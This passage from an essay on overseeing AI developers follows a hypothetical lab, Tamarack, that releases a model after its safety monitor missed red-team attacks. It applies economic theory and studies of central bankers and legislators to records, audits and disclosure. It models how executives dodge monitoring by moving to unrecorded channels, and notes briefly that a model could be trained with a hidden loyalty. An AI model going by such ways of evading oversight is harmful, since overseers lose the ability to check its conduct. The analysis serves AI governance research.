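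| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing; researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send information out | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Declarations and inspections of computing hardware, since large-scale research would stop | No new methods to leak |

They call the percentages very rough guesses and would like security experts to make their own. If the numbers are anywhere near right, secrecy achieves less than one might hope. Guarding the sites and filtering the reports would lower leakage by only 20 percentage points, because researchers would still go home knowing the ideas. Reducing it to 14% would require keeping the researchers from going home.

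One proposal is total research transparency. Model weights, much of the training data and some other sensitive information would stay inside the research data centres. Members of the public could ask for almost anything else, and a copy of every outgoing file would go into a public database. Total outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte a second, so a thief would need almost 12 days to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, even with exclusive use of the connection.

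Advocates of making safety evidence public argue mainly that governments and companies would make better decisions. An official judging whether a new design is safe can consult few experts who have seen the latest evidence, and most of them work for the companies being regulated. If the evidence were public, academics, competitors and critics could look for mistakes.

Their second reason is that companies and governments would find it harder to abuse their power, for example by training a model with a hidden loyalty, because the training would leave a public trail. They also expect companies to put less effort into racing to find new methods if competitors can copy each one immediately. They accept that more methods would reach secret projects, but they consider poor regulation the greater danger.

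They admit that this much openness could encourage "safety theatre", since a company that can't hide an embarrassing result may decide not to look for one. If Tamarack's testers knew the public would see their score that evening, they might choose 200 easier attacks.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic response, calls openness the "beating heart" of the plan's system for deciding on regulation. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan proposes no procedure for settling disputes about what this openness reveals. In the plan's own scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning on the job. Companies and non-profits around the world notice quickly, but the two governments still have to decide whether to forbid the work.

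The plan makes research activity visible but keeps deliberation mostly private. At Tamarack, the public would see that the monitor missed 14 attacks and that testing stopped on the ninth day, so the company's positive summary wouldn't mislead them. But they wouldn't hear the chief executive's telephone call, and they might never see the safety lead's memo.

### Minutes, logs and recordings

Minutes that record dissent would be the easiest way to fill the gap. For Tamarack, they could record in three sentences that the safety lead advised waiting until the monitor met the 2% limit, that the chief executive decided to release on Thursday, and that he gave a competitor's launch as his reason. Minutes leave out most of what people say, and this is partly intentional. According to Kellblog's *Board Meetings*, companies design board minutes to document a meeting without reproducing it.

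Whoever writes the minutes can still hide the objection behind a phrase like "some discussion of monitoring", which is accurate but too vague to be useful, so the dissenter should write her own sentence. Minutes of formal meetings also wouldn't be enough, because Tamarack's chief executive decided after a phone call. The company would need a rule that no release goes ahead until someone has written down the decision and any objections to it.

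Logs of how executives use powerful internal models could reveal things that meeting minutes leave out. An executive with early access to such a model could have it plan a political campaign or carry out a training run that no engineer would agree to do. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees have access to internal models, how senior they are, and which uses the company prohibits. A log would also show what a particular executive asked a model to do. Keeping one should take little effort, but it would have to be stored where the executives can't edit it.

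A conversation with a model can be close to private thought. A chief executive who expects an auditor to read it may not ask for the strongest argument against his plan, or may use a personal account to ask for it. The company could record every conversation but let the auditor read only a small part, such as instructions that change a model's training or weaken a safeguard, plus a small random sample. It should also stop executives from searching their staff's logs for signs of disloyalty.

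Recordings of meetings would capture the hesitation and tone that minutes lose. Kellblog opposes recording board meetings, because directors who know they are being recorded may avoid difficult questions and hesitate to dissent, and because the recording may later turn up in a lawsuit. Recording may be spreading anyway. a16z's *Everything is recorded now* claims that OpenAI "now runs with essentially everything recorded". a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, so its enthusiasm deserves some caution. If the claim is right, OpenAI already has the recordings, and the open questions are who may listen to them and how long the company keeps them.

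### Cockpit voice recorders

Aviation has long handled this problem with a compromise. A cockpit voice recorder picks up everything the crew says, but it overwrites itself after a set number of hours, so most flights leave no lasting record. After a crash, the NTSB is not allowed to publish the recording, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. It does so at a public hearing or, if it holds none, when it releases most of its other factual reports. The NTSB's *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) warns employees that they can face discipline for releasing the contents early or without permission.

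The U.S. Code also limits how people may use the material. Someone suing an airline can obtain unpublished parts only if a judge examines them privately and decides that a fair trial requires them. The judge must then restrict them to that case and keep them under seal. Nobody may use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules stop it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences.

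Some critics think this still hides too much. In January 2000, the NTSB's chairman objected after a television programme broadcast parts of the cockpit recording from the 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder*, a commentary on an aviation-law website, argues that the secrecy harms safety. According to the commentary, the recording showed that the crew had ignored sensible procedures and lost track of its surroundings.

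Tamarack could copy the basic design. It would record calls about releases, give the encrypted files to an outside custodian, and have the custodian erase them after two years if nothing went wrong. An investigator could open a file after a serious incident or a credible claim of deception. The safety lead would then have evidence beyond her own account of what the chief executive said in those ten minutes.

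Cockpit voice recorders are an imperfect model for recording executives. A reckless release, unlike a plane crash, can go unnoticed, so the custodian would also need to open some files at random. Executives' conversations mix safety with salaries, acquisitions and lawsuits, while flight crews talk mostly about flying. Protection from punishment helps investigators learn why competent people made a mistake, but a regulator who suspects an executive of lying needs to be able to use the recording against him. A law could protect honest doubts and mistakes but still allow the recording as evidence of deliberate deception.

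### A private doubt

Suppose Tamarack's chief executive tells his deputy on Wednesday night that he isn't sure the monitor is good enough, then approves the release on Thursday morning.

When an executive tells his deputy that he has doubts about releasing a powerful model, that isn't misconduct in itself. Anyone releasing such a model ought to have doubts, and an executive with none would be more worrying. If a newspaper publishes his remark, he will probably keep his next doubt to himself, and his deputy will lose the chance to answer it.

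The board still needs to know before the release what worried him and what changed his mind. At OpenAI, this explanation would naturally go first to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reportedly delay a release. A regulator could read the same explanation a few days later. Neither needs his exact words, which can stay sealed.

The case for keeping an executive's private words secret changes if he told the public something different. A comment on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* proposes that developers publish their leaders' own estimates of catastrophic risk. If Tamarack published 1% as its chief executive's estimate, but he had told his deputy 10%, keeping his words secret would protect a false statement.

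People suing Tamarack after an accident would also quote the doubt to prove that he knew of the danger. A law could provide that a recorded doubt is not proof of negligence on its own. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs made after an accident, which claimants generally can't use as proof of fault, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

### A false alarm

Suppose the safety lead writes that the model has a 20% chance of helping someone kill more than a hundred people within a year. A year without such an attack wouldn't prove her wrong, because an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. But six months later, her colleagues find that the test she relied on had accidentally given the model the answers. On a corrected test, the model can't provide that kind of help.

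The chief executive and the board committee should have received her estimate at once, along with the evidence. An evaluator or regulator should have had it within a day or two, partly because an outsider might have spotted the faulty test within a week. If there had been a real danger that people could protect themselves against, officials should have warned the public. Otherwise, publishing an unchecked figure could frighten people needlessly, cut the company's value by billions, and deter the safety team from writing down such a high estimate again. Publishing it later, with the correction, would do much less harm and would let outsiders see how Tamarack treated alarming advice.

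A long run of estimates is a fairer test of her judgement than one honest mistake. If she gave twenty separate events a 20% chance each, about four should have happened. If none did, people would have reason to discount her next warning.

| Record | Board committee | Regulator or evaluator | Public | Prohibited use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive's worry, and what resolved it | Before release | Within a week | In summary, at release | Sole proof of negligence |
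| His exact words | After an incident or evidence of deception | After an incident or evidence of deception | Relevant parts, once an investigation ends | Sole proof of negligence |
| The safety lead's estimate and evidence | Immediately | Within two days | With any correction, or after a year at the latest | Dismissal or lower pay for an honest error |

Different periods might also be reasonable, but Tamarack would have to set them before anyone knew whether a doubt or an estimate was right. Otherwise the chief executive could publish the safety lead's false alarm the next day and withhold the warnings that proved correct.

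## How being observed changes incentives

Tamarack's executives would know the rules about who may see their records and when, and might behave better as a result. They might instead behave as before and stop writing things down, so whoever sets the rules has to predict how people will respond.

### Deterrence, and the way around it

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person breaks a rule if they expect to gain more from it, allowing for possible punishment, than from anything else they could do. He doesn't assume that people have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly.

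The simplest version has three numbers. G is what the person gains by breaking the rule, p is the probability that somebody detects and punishes it, and S is the sanction, in the same units as G. A person who weighs risks evenly is deterred when G is less than p × S. If G is 10 and S is 40, p has to exceed 10/40, or 0.25, to deter them. At p = 0.3 the expected sanction is 12, so breaking the rule leaves the person 2 worse off on average.

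Detection can fail to deter violations when the penalties are small. If a developer gains $100 million from a violation, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million won't deter it even if detection is certain, although executives may also fear for their jobs and reputations. Somebody also has to act on the information disclosed. *Does Transparency Improve Public Policy?* (2025) suggests that disclosure works only where pressure groups can use the information.

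Suppose that Tamarack's chief executive wants to mislead the board about the failed monitor test. He gains 10 if he succeeds and loses 40 if he is caught. He could do it by email, which an overseer may read, or by phone. Phoning takes time and trouble, which he counts as a loss of 3, but his chance of being caught is only 0.05. Misleading the board by phone is therefore worth 10 − 3 − (0.05 × 40), or 5.

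| Chance of detection by email | Value of using email | Value of using the phone | What he does | His actual chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6 | 5 | Emails | 10% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 5 | Phones | 5% |
| 0.30 | −2 | 5 | Phones | 5% |

When p is 0.30, the chief executive still misleads the board, but he does it by phone and is half as likely to be caught as he was under the laxer regime. He switches to the phone once p passes 0.125, well before the 0.25 that would deter him if he had only email. An overseer who reads the email archive would find no lies in it and might conclude that the policy had worked. The economist Eric Langlais derives a similar paradox in a model of crime, where tougher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests and more offences.

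Raising the sanction helps less than one might expect. If S doubles to 80, the phone call is still worth 3, and its advantage over email grows from 7 to 17. S would have to exceed 140 to stop the call. Researchers on law enforcement have focused mostly on the government's efforts to catch violators, but Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* argues that violators' efforts to avoid being caught are in practice half the problem of law enforcement.

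The overseer would do better to focus on discouraging the phone call. The call is no longer worthwhile if the chance of detecting it rises above 0.175 or the burden of making it exceeds 8. Requiring a written record before every release would help raise the chance of detection, because the overseer could then treat a missing record as a violation. However, it wouldn't catch an executive who writes down a false reason.

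People may also move their conversations off the record even when they have done nothing wrong. Swank and Visser (2007), in *Is transparency to no avail?*, model a committee whose members want to make a good decision but also to look competent. Competent people would see the facts the same way, so the public takes disagreement as a sign that somebody is incompetent. The members therefore argue where nobody takes minutes, such as at lunch, and show the public a united front.

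An archive can look clean because executives were deterred or because they moved sensitive discussions off the record, so an overseer needs other evidence to tell which happened. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, predict that recorded disagreement will drop while informal meetings appear. At Tamarack, the overseer could look for a rise in phone calls just before releases and for decisions recorded without any prior discussion. If executives were deterred, their decisions should improve, for example with fewer releases going ahead after a failed test.

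### When more information helps

Economic theory also provides a strong argument for observing people. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) considers an employer who sees a result but not how hard the worker tried. The result depends partly on luck, so pay based on the result alone rewards lucky workers and punishes unlucky ones. Holmstrom proved that also basing pay on a second piece of information, such as a supervisor's report, can make the contract better for both sides exactly when that information reveals something about effort that the result doesn't.

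Let *x* be the result, *y* the report and *a* the worker's effort. The report is useless if the probability of seeing *x* and *y* together can be written as g(*x*, *y*) × h(*x*, *a*). Effort appears only in h, which doesn't depend on the report, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about effort from *y*.

One of Holmstrom's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. Some breakdowns come from parts he maintains and others from parts he can't control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the contract can pay the repairman more when the fault was outside his control. The same reasoning applies to a release. A year without an accident is weak evidence that Tamarack's chief executive was careful, since he may have been lucky. A log showing that testers had nine days instead of twenty-one provides evidence about his care that the accident record doesn't.

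The report can help even if it is very noisy, and the employer needn't collect it every time. Holmstrom notes that an employer can save money by investigating only after a bad result or by checking at random. Random checks suit AI developers better because a careless release can go unnoticed.

His theorem assumes that information is free and that both sides can sign an enforceable contract tying pay to what the employer observes. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring has no benefit when the worker is indifferent to risk, because the worker can then take on all the gains and losses. That exception is unlikely to excuse AI executives from scrutiny, since none of them could cover the losses from a catastrophe.

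The bigger problem is that the public has no contract with Tamarack's chief executive that raises his pay when the logs look good. Outside observation affects him and his safety staff largely through their reputations, and people protecting a reputation may respond to observation quite differently from people whose pay depends on what observers see.

### Experts who say what an able person would say

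In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the economist Andrea Prat (2005) studies what happens when an expert cares about seeming able and can't be paid by results. Prat distinguishes between observing the expert's action, such as a recommendation to release a model, and observing its consequence, meaning whether the recommendation turned out to be right.

His main example translates easily into a safety review. Suppose half of all models have a hidden flaw, and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer always notices a flaw when there is one, but can only guess when there isn't. Other reviewers always guess. An observer who sees what a reviewer reported, and later learns the truth, would estimate the chance that the reviewer is able as follows:

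- A report of "flaw" gives 2/3 if the flaw was real and 1/2 if it wasn't.
- A report of "no flaw" gives 0 if there was a flaw and 1/2 if there wasn't.

Reporting a flaw never makes a reviewer look worse and sometimes makes them look better, so every reviewer has reason to report one whatever they saw, and the reports carry no information. But if the observer learns only whether a reviewer was right, the observer's estimate of the reviewer is 3/5 after a correct report and 2/5 after a mistake. Reviewers then do best by following their own evidence, and they are right five times in eight.

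So an observer can benefit from promising not to look at the action. The promise is hard to keep, because once the reviewer has reported, the observer always learns more by looking. A law or contract would probably have to enforce it.

Prat also found that only the fear of being proved wrong deters this kind of conformity, so watching actions is safer when the observer is more likely to learn their consequences. He concludes that an observer should not see a decision before its consequences are known. With a dangerous AI model, an overseer who followed this advice might have to wait for the accident that the review was supposed to prevent.

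### A reviewer who doubts a model

Pressure to conform can also lead reviewers to reassure overseers. Suppose an overseer thinks a model is 80% likely to be safe and asks a reviewer, who answers "safe" or "unsafe". Half of reviewers are able and reach the right view 90% of the time, whether the model is safe or not. The others are right 50% of the time. The reviewer doesn't know which type she is and cares only about how likely the overseer thinks it is that she is able. The overseer assumes that her answer is her honest view.

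If the overseer never learns the truth, the estimate depends only on what each type of reviewer tends to say:

1. An able reviewer says "safe" with probability (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74, and any other reviewer does so with probability 0.50.
2. The two types are equally common, so after "safe" the estimate that she is able is 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or about 0.60.
3. The corresponding probabilities for "unsafe" are 0.26 and 0.50, so the estimate is 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or about 0.34.

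A reviewer who privately thinks the model is unsafe gains about 0.25 by saying "safe".

Now suppose the overseer will learn the truth later. If the reviewer's answer is correct, the overseer's estimate of the chance that she is the more accurate type is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. If it is wrong, the estimate is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. The reviewer therefore has to work out how likely she is to be right. Averaged over the two types, reviewers are right 70% of the time, so a reviewer who forms an "unsafe" view puts the chance that the model is safe at (0.8 × 0.3) / [(0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7)], or about 0.63.

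| What she says | Expected estimate if nobody learns the truth | Expected estimate if the overseer learns it later |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 0.60 | (0.63 × 0.64) + (0.37 × 0.17) = 0.47 |
| "Unsafe" | 0.34 | (0.37 × 0.64) + (0.63 × 0.17) = 0.34 |
| Gain from saying "safe" | about 0.25 | about 0.13 |

If the overseer learns the truth, reviewers' temptation to say "safe" is halved. If the truth comes out only half the time, the gain from saying "safe" is about 0.19. An overseer who realised that every reviewer was saying "safe" would stop learning anything from them.

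The leftover 0.13 doesn't arise in Prat's model because he assumes the expert's evidence is strong enough to change which answer is more likely to be right. That assumption fails here because the overseer starts out 80% confident and a typical reviewer is right only 70% of the time. If the overseer started at 60%, learning the truth would turn a gain of 0.08 from a false "safe" into a loss of about 0.10. The tipping point is a starting confidence of 70%. Reviewers are therefore most tempted to conform when the developer has a good reputation and problems are least expected.

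A reviewer who answers "safe" because the model is probably safe can still lead the overseer to the wrong decision. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model does three times as much harm as needlessly delaying a safe one. Delay is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 25%. Before the review the chance is 20%, so the overseer would allow the release. The reviewer's honest view would raise it to 37% and should stop the release, but she has a reason to keep it to herself.

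In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden (2012) find that when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, letting an observer see the consequences of an expert's action can make matters worse, because it encourages the expert to choose whatever is most likely to be true. They also find that when the observer starts out confident enough, observing both the action and its consequences is never best.

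A simple remedy is to ask the reviewer for a probability instead of a verdict. She could then report, for example, a 37% chance that the model is unsafe, and the overseer could judge her estimates over many releases. She might still lower the figure towards 20% to match what the overseer believes. To check for this, the overseer could have several reviewers give anonymous estimates before they sign named ones. If the named estimates are consistently closer to what the overseer already believed, the reviewers are probably conforming.

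But secrecy can also lead experts to make worse decisions. In Levy's *Decision Making in Committees* (2007), members whose individual votes are secret tend to go along with the committee's existing bias. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often. A release committee that needs a supermajority to delay a launch might likewise approve too many launches when outsiders can't see how each member voted.

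### Effort that goes where the overseer looks

When an overseer measures one part of a safety team's work, that part becomes more rewarding, which can draw the team's limited time away from the rest. Economists call this problem multitasking. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes how he moved beyond simple pay for performance to study it.

Suppose Tamarack's testers split their week between a standard set of 200 attacks and an open-ended search for new ones. If a regulator begins to publish the monitor's miss rate on the standard set, the testers have a reason to spend the whole week on that set. The miss rate might fall from 7% to 3% while the monitor became easier to beat with an attack nobody had tried, so the company could become less safe even if everyone worked hard and honestly.

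Disclosure at predictable times can also mislead overseers. Prat mentions American investment funds, which disclosed their holdings every six months when he wrote. A manager could rearrange the portfolio just before the disclosure date and change it back afterwards, a practice known as window dressing. Similarly, an AI developer that knows an audit covers March could work more carefully that month than in others.

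Narrow questions cause a similar problem. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR evaluator describes preparing the questionnaire for METR's review of four developers. METR had to show that each question was connected to the risk of misalignment, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of the evaluator compared the exercise to checking a building's security by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" A company can answer such questions carefully without looking for problems it doesn't already know about.

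Overseers can distort their own work by favoring what is easy to measure. *How to Deter Crimes?* warns that governments may put resources into crimes they can count, such as burglary, and neglect ones they can't observe, such as corruption. Similarly, an AI regulator might prefer counting late incident reports to investigating whether an executive misled the board.

To detect measurement distortion, an overseer needs a test the company didn't expect. If Tamarack's monitor misses 3% of the published attacks and 15% of a fresh set of similar difficulty, the improvement came mostly from practice on the published set. A real improvement should largely carry over to the fresh attacks.

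### Overseers who see and keep quiet

An overseer that depends on a developer has reasons to be lenient, as METR's admissions about its need for access suggest. If the overseer drifts towards the developer's interests, it has been captured, which can happen without bribery. For example, an evaluator may accept an explanation that would not have satisfied it a year earlier.

Capture reduces p, because p includes the chance that somebody acts on what they find. Suppose the overseer detects 30% of the chief executive's misleading emails but acts on only a third of those. His chance of punishment falls to 0.10, so misleading the board by email is worth 6 to him, more than the 5 he would get by phoning. Unlike displacement, which leaves little evidence in the overseer's files, capture leaves evidence there that nobody uses.

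A second overseer with no ties to the company could check for capture by grading the evidence in a sample of the first overseer's files without seeing the first overseer's conclusions. If the second overseer is consistently harsher, especially about cases that arose shortly before the first overseer's contract came up for renewal, the first has probably become too lenient. A single disagreement would prove little, since honest experts often differ.

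Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes GAAIA, a federal bill that, like the FRONTIER Act, would require frontier developers to retain a licensed auditor. An auditor that could lose its licence for leniency would have a reason to resist pressure from its client. But the licensing body could itself come to depend on the developers for expertise and staff.

### Support for people who object

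Observation can also help someone inside the company who already wants to do the right thing. Suppose Tamarack's safety lead values stopping the release at 20, but would lose goodwill and career prospects she values at 5 by objecting. If she has a 10% chance of changing the chief executive's mind, objecting is worth 2 − 5, or −3, so she stays quiet. If she can tell him that an evaluator will read her memo and ask him to respond, her chance might rise to 40%. Objecting is then worth 8 − 5, or 3, so she speaks up.

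The evaluator may influence the chief executive without ever acting. He knows that he can no longer claim nobody warned him, so ignoring the safety employee's objection has become riskier. Protection from retaliation reduces the harm she expects from objecting. If that harm were only 1, she would speak up even with a 10% chance of success.

One dissenter can also make it easier for others to object. In Swank and Visser's model, committee members may agree in private to support a poor decision, but they still have to follow through at the formal meeting. The member who cares least about reputation has the strongest incentive to dissent there. Once someone does, the committee no longer appears united, so the others have less to lose by dissenting too. This limits how far the committee can depart from a good decision in private. In the published version of the paper, Swank and Visser (2013)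 conclude that transparency doesn't improve accountability but might improve the decision.

An overseer would expect more written objections, some citing the overseer, and more decisions that changed after an objection. If objections increase but decisions stay the same, staff may be writing objections only to protect themselves. A fall in objections is harder to interpret, because staff may be afraid to object or executives may have started fixing problems before anyone complains. Longer tests and more delayed releases would suggest the second explanation.

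### Watching one developer or all of them

Suppose Tamarack now has a competitor, Larchwood. Tamarack publishes its 7% miss rate, while Larchwood misses 12% of the same attacks and publishes nothing. Customers who see only Tamarack's miss rate may choose Larchwood. If they do, Tamarack loses business because it published, and its executives have a reason to disclose less next time or to run easier tests.

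The penalty would disappear if customers assumed the worst about any company that stayed silent, but they would need to know that Larchwood had run the test and was hiding the result. An overseer who tested both companies and published both scores would solve the problem more directly, and the same disclosure would then work in Tamarack's favour.

Observing every developer may also make it easier for each to be cautious. Suppose two companies each earn 6 a month if both are cautious and 3 if both race. If only one races, it earns 8 and the other earns 1. When neither can see what the other is doing, each earns more by racing, whichever choice the other makes. When both can see, a company that starts racing earns an extra 2 a month until its competitor notices and starts racing too. After that, it earns 3 a month less than when both were cautious.

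Observation has to be fast and continuous to discourage racing, and an annual audit might come too late. A company caught after one month loses its extra profit within another month. A company that races secretly for two years gains 48, which would take 16 months of mutual racing to cancel, and by then the company might be too far ahead to catch.

Lawfare describes the openness in AI 2040 as a way to prevent a race. A METR evaluator who praised this openness argues that it would let each side take time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners. But Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. That would add more parties to watch, and one unobserved competitor could make the rest doubt that holding back is worthwhile.

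Letting companies see each other's progress could even start a race. A company that thought it was level with its competitors might speed up if it learned that one of them was two months ahead. Mutual observation supports restraint only if the companies have agreed on what restraint means and expect a response when one of them breaks the agreement.

The same evaluator suggests that researchers at competing companies would be especially good at spotting violations, because they have the expertise and the strongest incentives to expose them. They would be harder to capture than an evaluator who needs to be invited back. But they would also benefit from exaggerating a competitor's faults, so someone without a stake in either company would have to check their accusations.

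## What studies show about conduct under observation

Economic models predict that people who expect an audience will prepare more and disagree less, but the models can't determine which effect is larger. Researchers have tried to measure both effects among central bankers, and others have studied legislators, pollution auditors, banks and factory workers. None of these studies included AI executives or safety staff, so applying the findings to a company like Tamarack takes some guesswork. Most of the studies do have a comparison group, which stories from inside AI developers lack.

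### Central bankers on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members assumed that their future remarks would come out on the same schedule. Greenspan had warned Congress that publicity could turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

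The members hadn't asked for this change and most didn't expect it, so it resembles an experiment. The same people made the same kind of decision before and after they knew outsiders would read their words.

To measure disagreement, Meade (2005) read transcripts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting meetings and noted whether each member accepted the interest rate that Greenspan proposed. Members objected aloud much more often than they voted against him. Meade mentions a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in private conference votes and 9% in official decisions. An overseer who saw only the final vote of an AI developer's release committee could miss most of the disagreement.

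Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, compared the committee's discussions before and after 1993 and found that members became less inclined to voice disagreement with Greenspan, as he had feared. But the economy also changed in those years, so members may have disagreed less because they had fewer difficult questions to settle.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, dealt with this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans. A recession affects what everybody talks about, but publicity should matter more to newcomers, who still have a reputation to make, than to people who have spent decades at the Federal Reserve. If newcomers' behaviour changed more than veterans' after 1993, reputation is a likely reason.

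The study covered the 19 members serving at the time of the revelation, over the four years before it and the four years after. This gave about 900 observations, each of one member at one meeting. The researchers counted statements, questions and numbers, and used software to sort the words into 40 topics. They also split each meeting in two. In the first discussion, members described the state of the economy, after preparing for several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others reacted.

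The table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years of experience, as a percentage of the average before the revelation. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if publicity had no effect.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% (p < 0.001) | +78% (p = 0.017) |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% (p = 0.016) |
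| Separate statements | No clear difference | −34% (p = 0.010) |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% (p = 0.025) |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more. They brought more data and raised a slightly wider range of subjects when describing the economy. But when the committee turned to policy, they gave their views in a few long statements, asked fewer questions and kept closer to what their colleagues were discussing.

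The evidence of better preparation is a little weaker than the first row suggests. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the revelation had come in October 1990, when nothing had happened. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy rose by 47.5% around that false date, almost as much as around the real one. The estimate is imprecise and could easily be chance (p = 0.23), so they treat it as noise. They are probably right, because their other measures of data use showed no such rise around the false date. The better evidence is that newcomers also spent relatively more time on data-heavy topics after the real revelation (p = 0.005).

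The evidence on dissent is weaker. The 3.5% difference is small, and it loses statistical significance if the software sorts the words into 70 topics. The estimated chance of dissent, averaged over all 19 members, barely changed. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent to compare newcomers with veterans, the result was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant.

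The drop in questions and short exchanges held up much better. The Federal Reserve began lightly editing its transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some interjections, but editors had no obvious reason to cut newcomers' questions more than veterans'. The drop matters for safety reviews because committees often discover mistakes when somebody asks an awkward question. Tamarack's release committee could still record a respectable number of dissents after its members had stopped asking how the monitor was tested.

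Hansen and colleagues also tried to assess whether the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of debate. They reasoned that a member who contributes useful information will influence what colleagues talk about later. After 1993, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity between speakers. They concluded that the benefit from preparation was at least as strong as the harm from conformity. However, they did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved, and newcomers' greater influence on discussion doesn't show that they did.

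The economic models also predict that committees will move their real arguments into private meetings. Greenspan did talk individually with the governors, who worked in the same buildings in Washington, but the presidents of the regional banks had fewer chances to speak to him informally. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors from the sample, their main results got stronger, so private talks in Washington probably don't explain those results. Some arguments may still have moved into those talks.

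At an AI developer, safety staff resemble the newcomers more than the chief executive does. An employee in her second job has good reason to worry about how a transcript will make her look, while a famous founder with a large stake may worry much less. The study therefore suggests that publishing deliberations could discourage the people whose doubts an overseer most wants to hear from speaking up, and affect the person who makes the decision less. The five-year delay also limits the comparison, because an evaluator inside an AI developer might read a message the same week. Hansen and colleagues left the committee's conference calls out of their main analysis, so their results may not hold for a decision like the one Tamarack's chief executive made by phone.

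The Bank of England gets some of the benefit of transparency with fewer drawbacks. Its rate-setters debate freely on one day and read out prepared statements on another. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. An AI developer could similarly keep the debate about a release confidential and give overseers each participant's written position.

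### Publicity without voters

Committee members at the Federal Reserve worried about how outsiders would judge their expertise. Employees may worry more about their own superiors, as legislators did in an experiment in Vietnam, where the Communist Party is the only legal party and officials decide who may stand for re-election.

Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper. They randomly chose 144 members of Vietnam's National Assembly and gave each a public web page with a profile, transcripts and a scorecard. During the June 2010 session, the newspaper updated the scorecards daily with how many speeches each delegate made, how many questions they asked ministers and how many of these criticised the government. The other 318 delegates had no page and served as the comparison group.

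On average, publicity made no detectable difference to how many questions delegates asked. The estimated effect was 0.016 extra questions per delegate, with a standard error of 0.146. But delegates without a page averaged only about a third of a question each, and most asked none. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.27 fewer questions to 0.30 more, so the experiment can't rule out that publicity eliminated most questions or nearly doubled them.

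Malesky and colleagues also compared provinces with more and less internet access. In provinces where about 8% of residents had an internet subscription, such as Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, delegates with a page asked about one fewer question than the comparison group, and the share of their questions that were critical was about 12 percentage points lower. These delegates seem to have grown cautious where constituents were most likely to see the page.

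Malesky and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative, since they assigned the web pages at random but not the internet access. The negative results also depend heavily on a few well-connected places, because the average province had only about 1.3 subscriptions per 100 residents, a level at which their own estimates imply almost no effect. The estimated effect on questions shrinks by about two-thirds when delegates are compared with their average over five earlier sessions instead of only the most recent one. Anderson disputed the pessimistic reading in *Sunshine works*, a reply from the World Bank.

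In the well-connected provinces, delegates with a page also gave more speeches on draft laws, which show effort but rarely embarrass a minister. Safety staff at AI developers might likewise respond to observation by writing longer reports on uncontroversial risks while avoiding the question of whether to delay a launch.

In the following year's election, delegates with a page were also 9.5 percentage points less likely to be renominated, when the typical renomination rate was about 36%. The standard error was 5.2 points, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Malesky and colleagues think officials punished these delegates for their extra visibility, and they found no sign that voters had rewarded it.

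An AI company differs from a one-party state in that its employees can leave. But a safety researcher still depends on her manager for promotion and interesting work, and the public that benefits from her candour has no control over either. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers who dealt with outsiders will have reminded others of this, whatever the real reason for it. Publicity is more likely to make people speak up when the people who value their honesty also have some power over their careers.

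Phan (2025), in *Safety in Numbers*, argues that where officials are seldom held to account, transparency can encourage corruption by changing their beliefs about its risks. An AI executive who read a public list of forty broken commitments, none of them penalized, might similarly conclude that breaking a commitment carries little risk.

### What happens when the examiners leave

People can be observed through inspection as well as publicity. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied what happened to a group of lenders when much of their inspection suddenly stopped.

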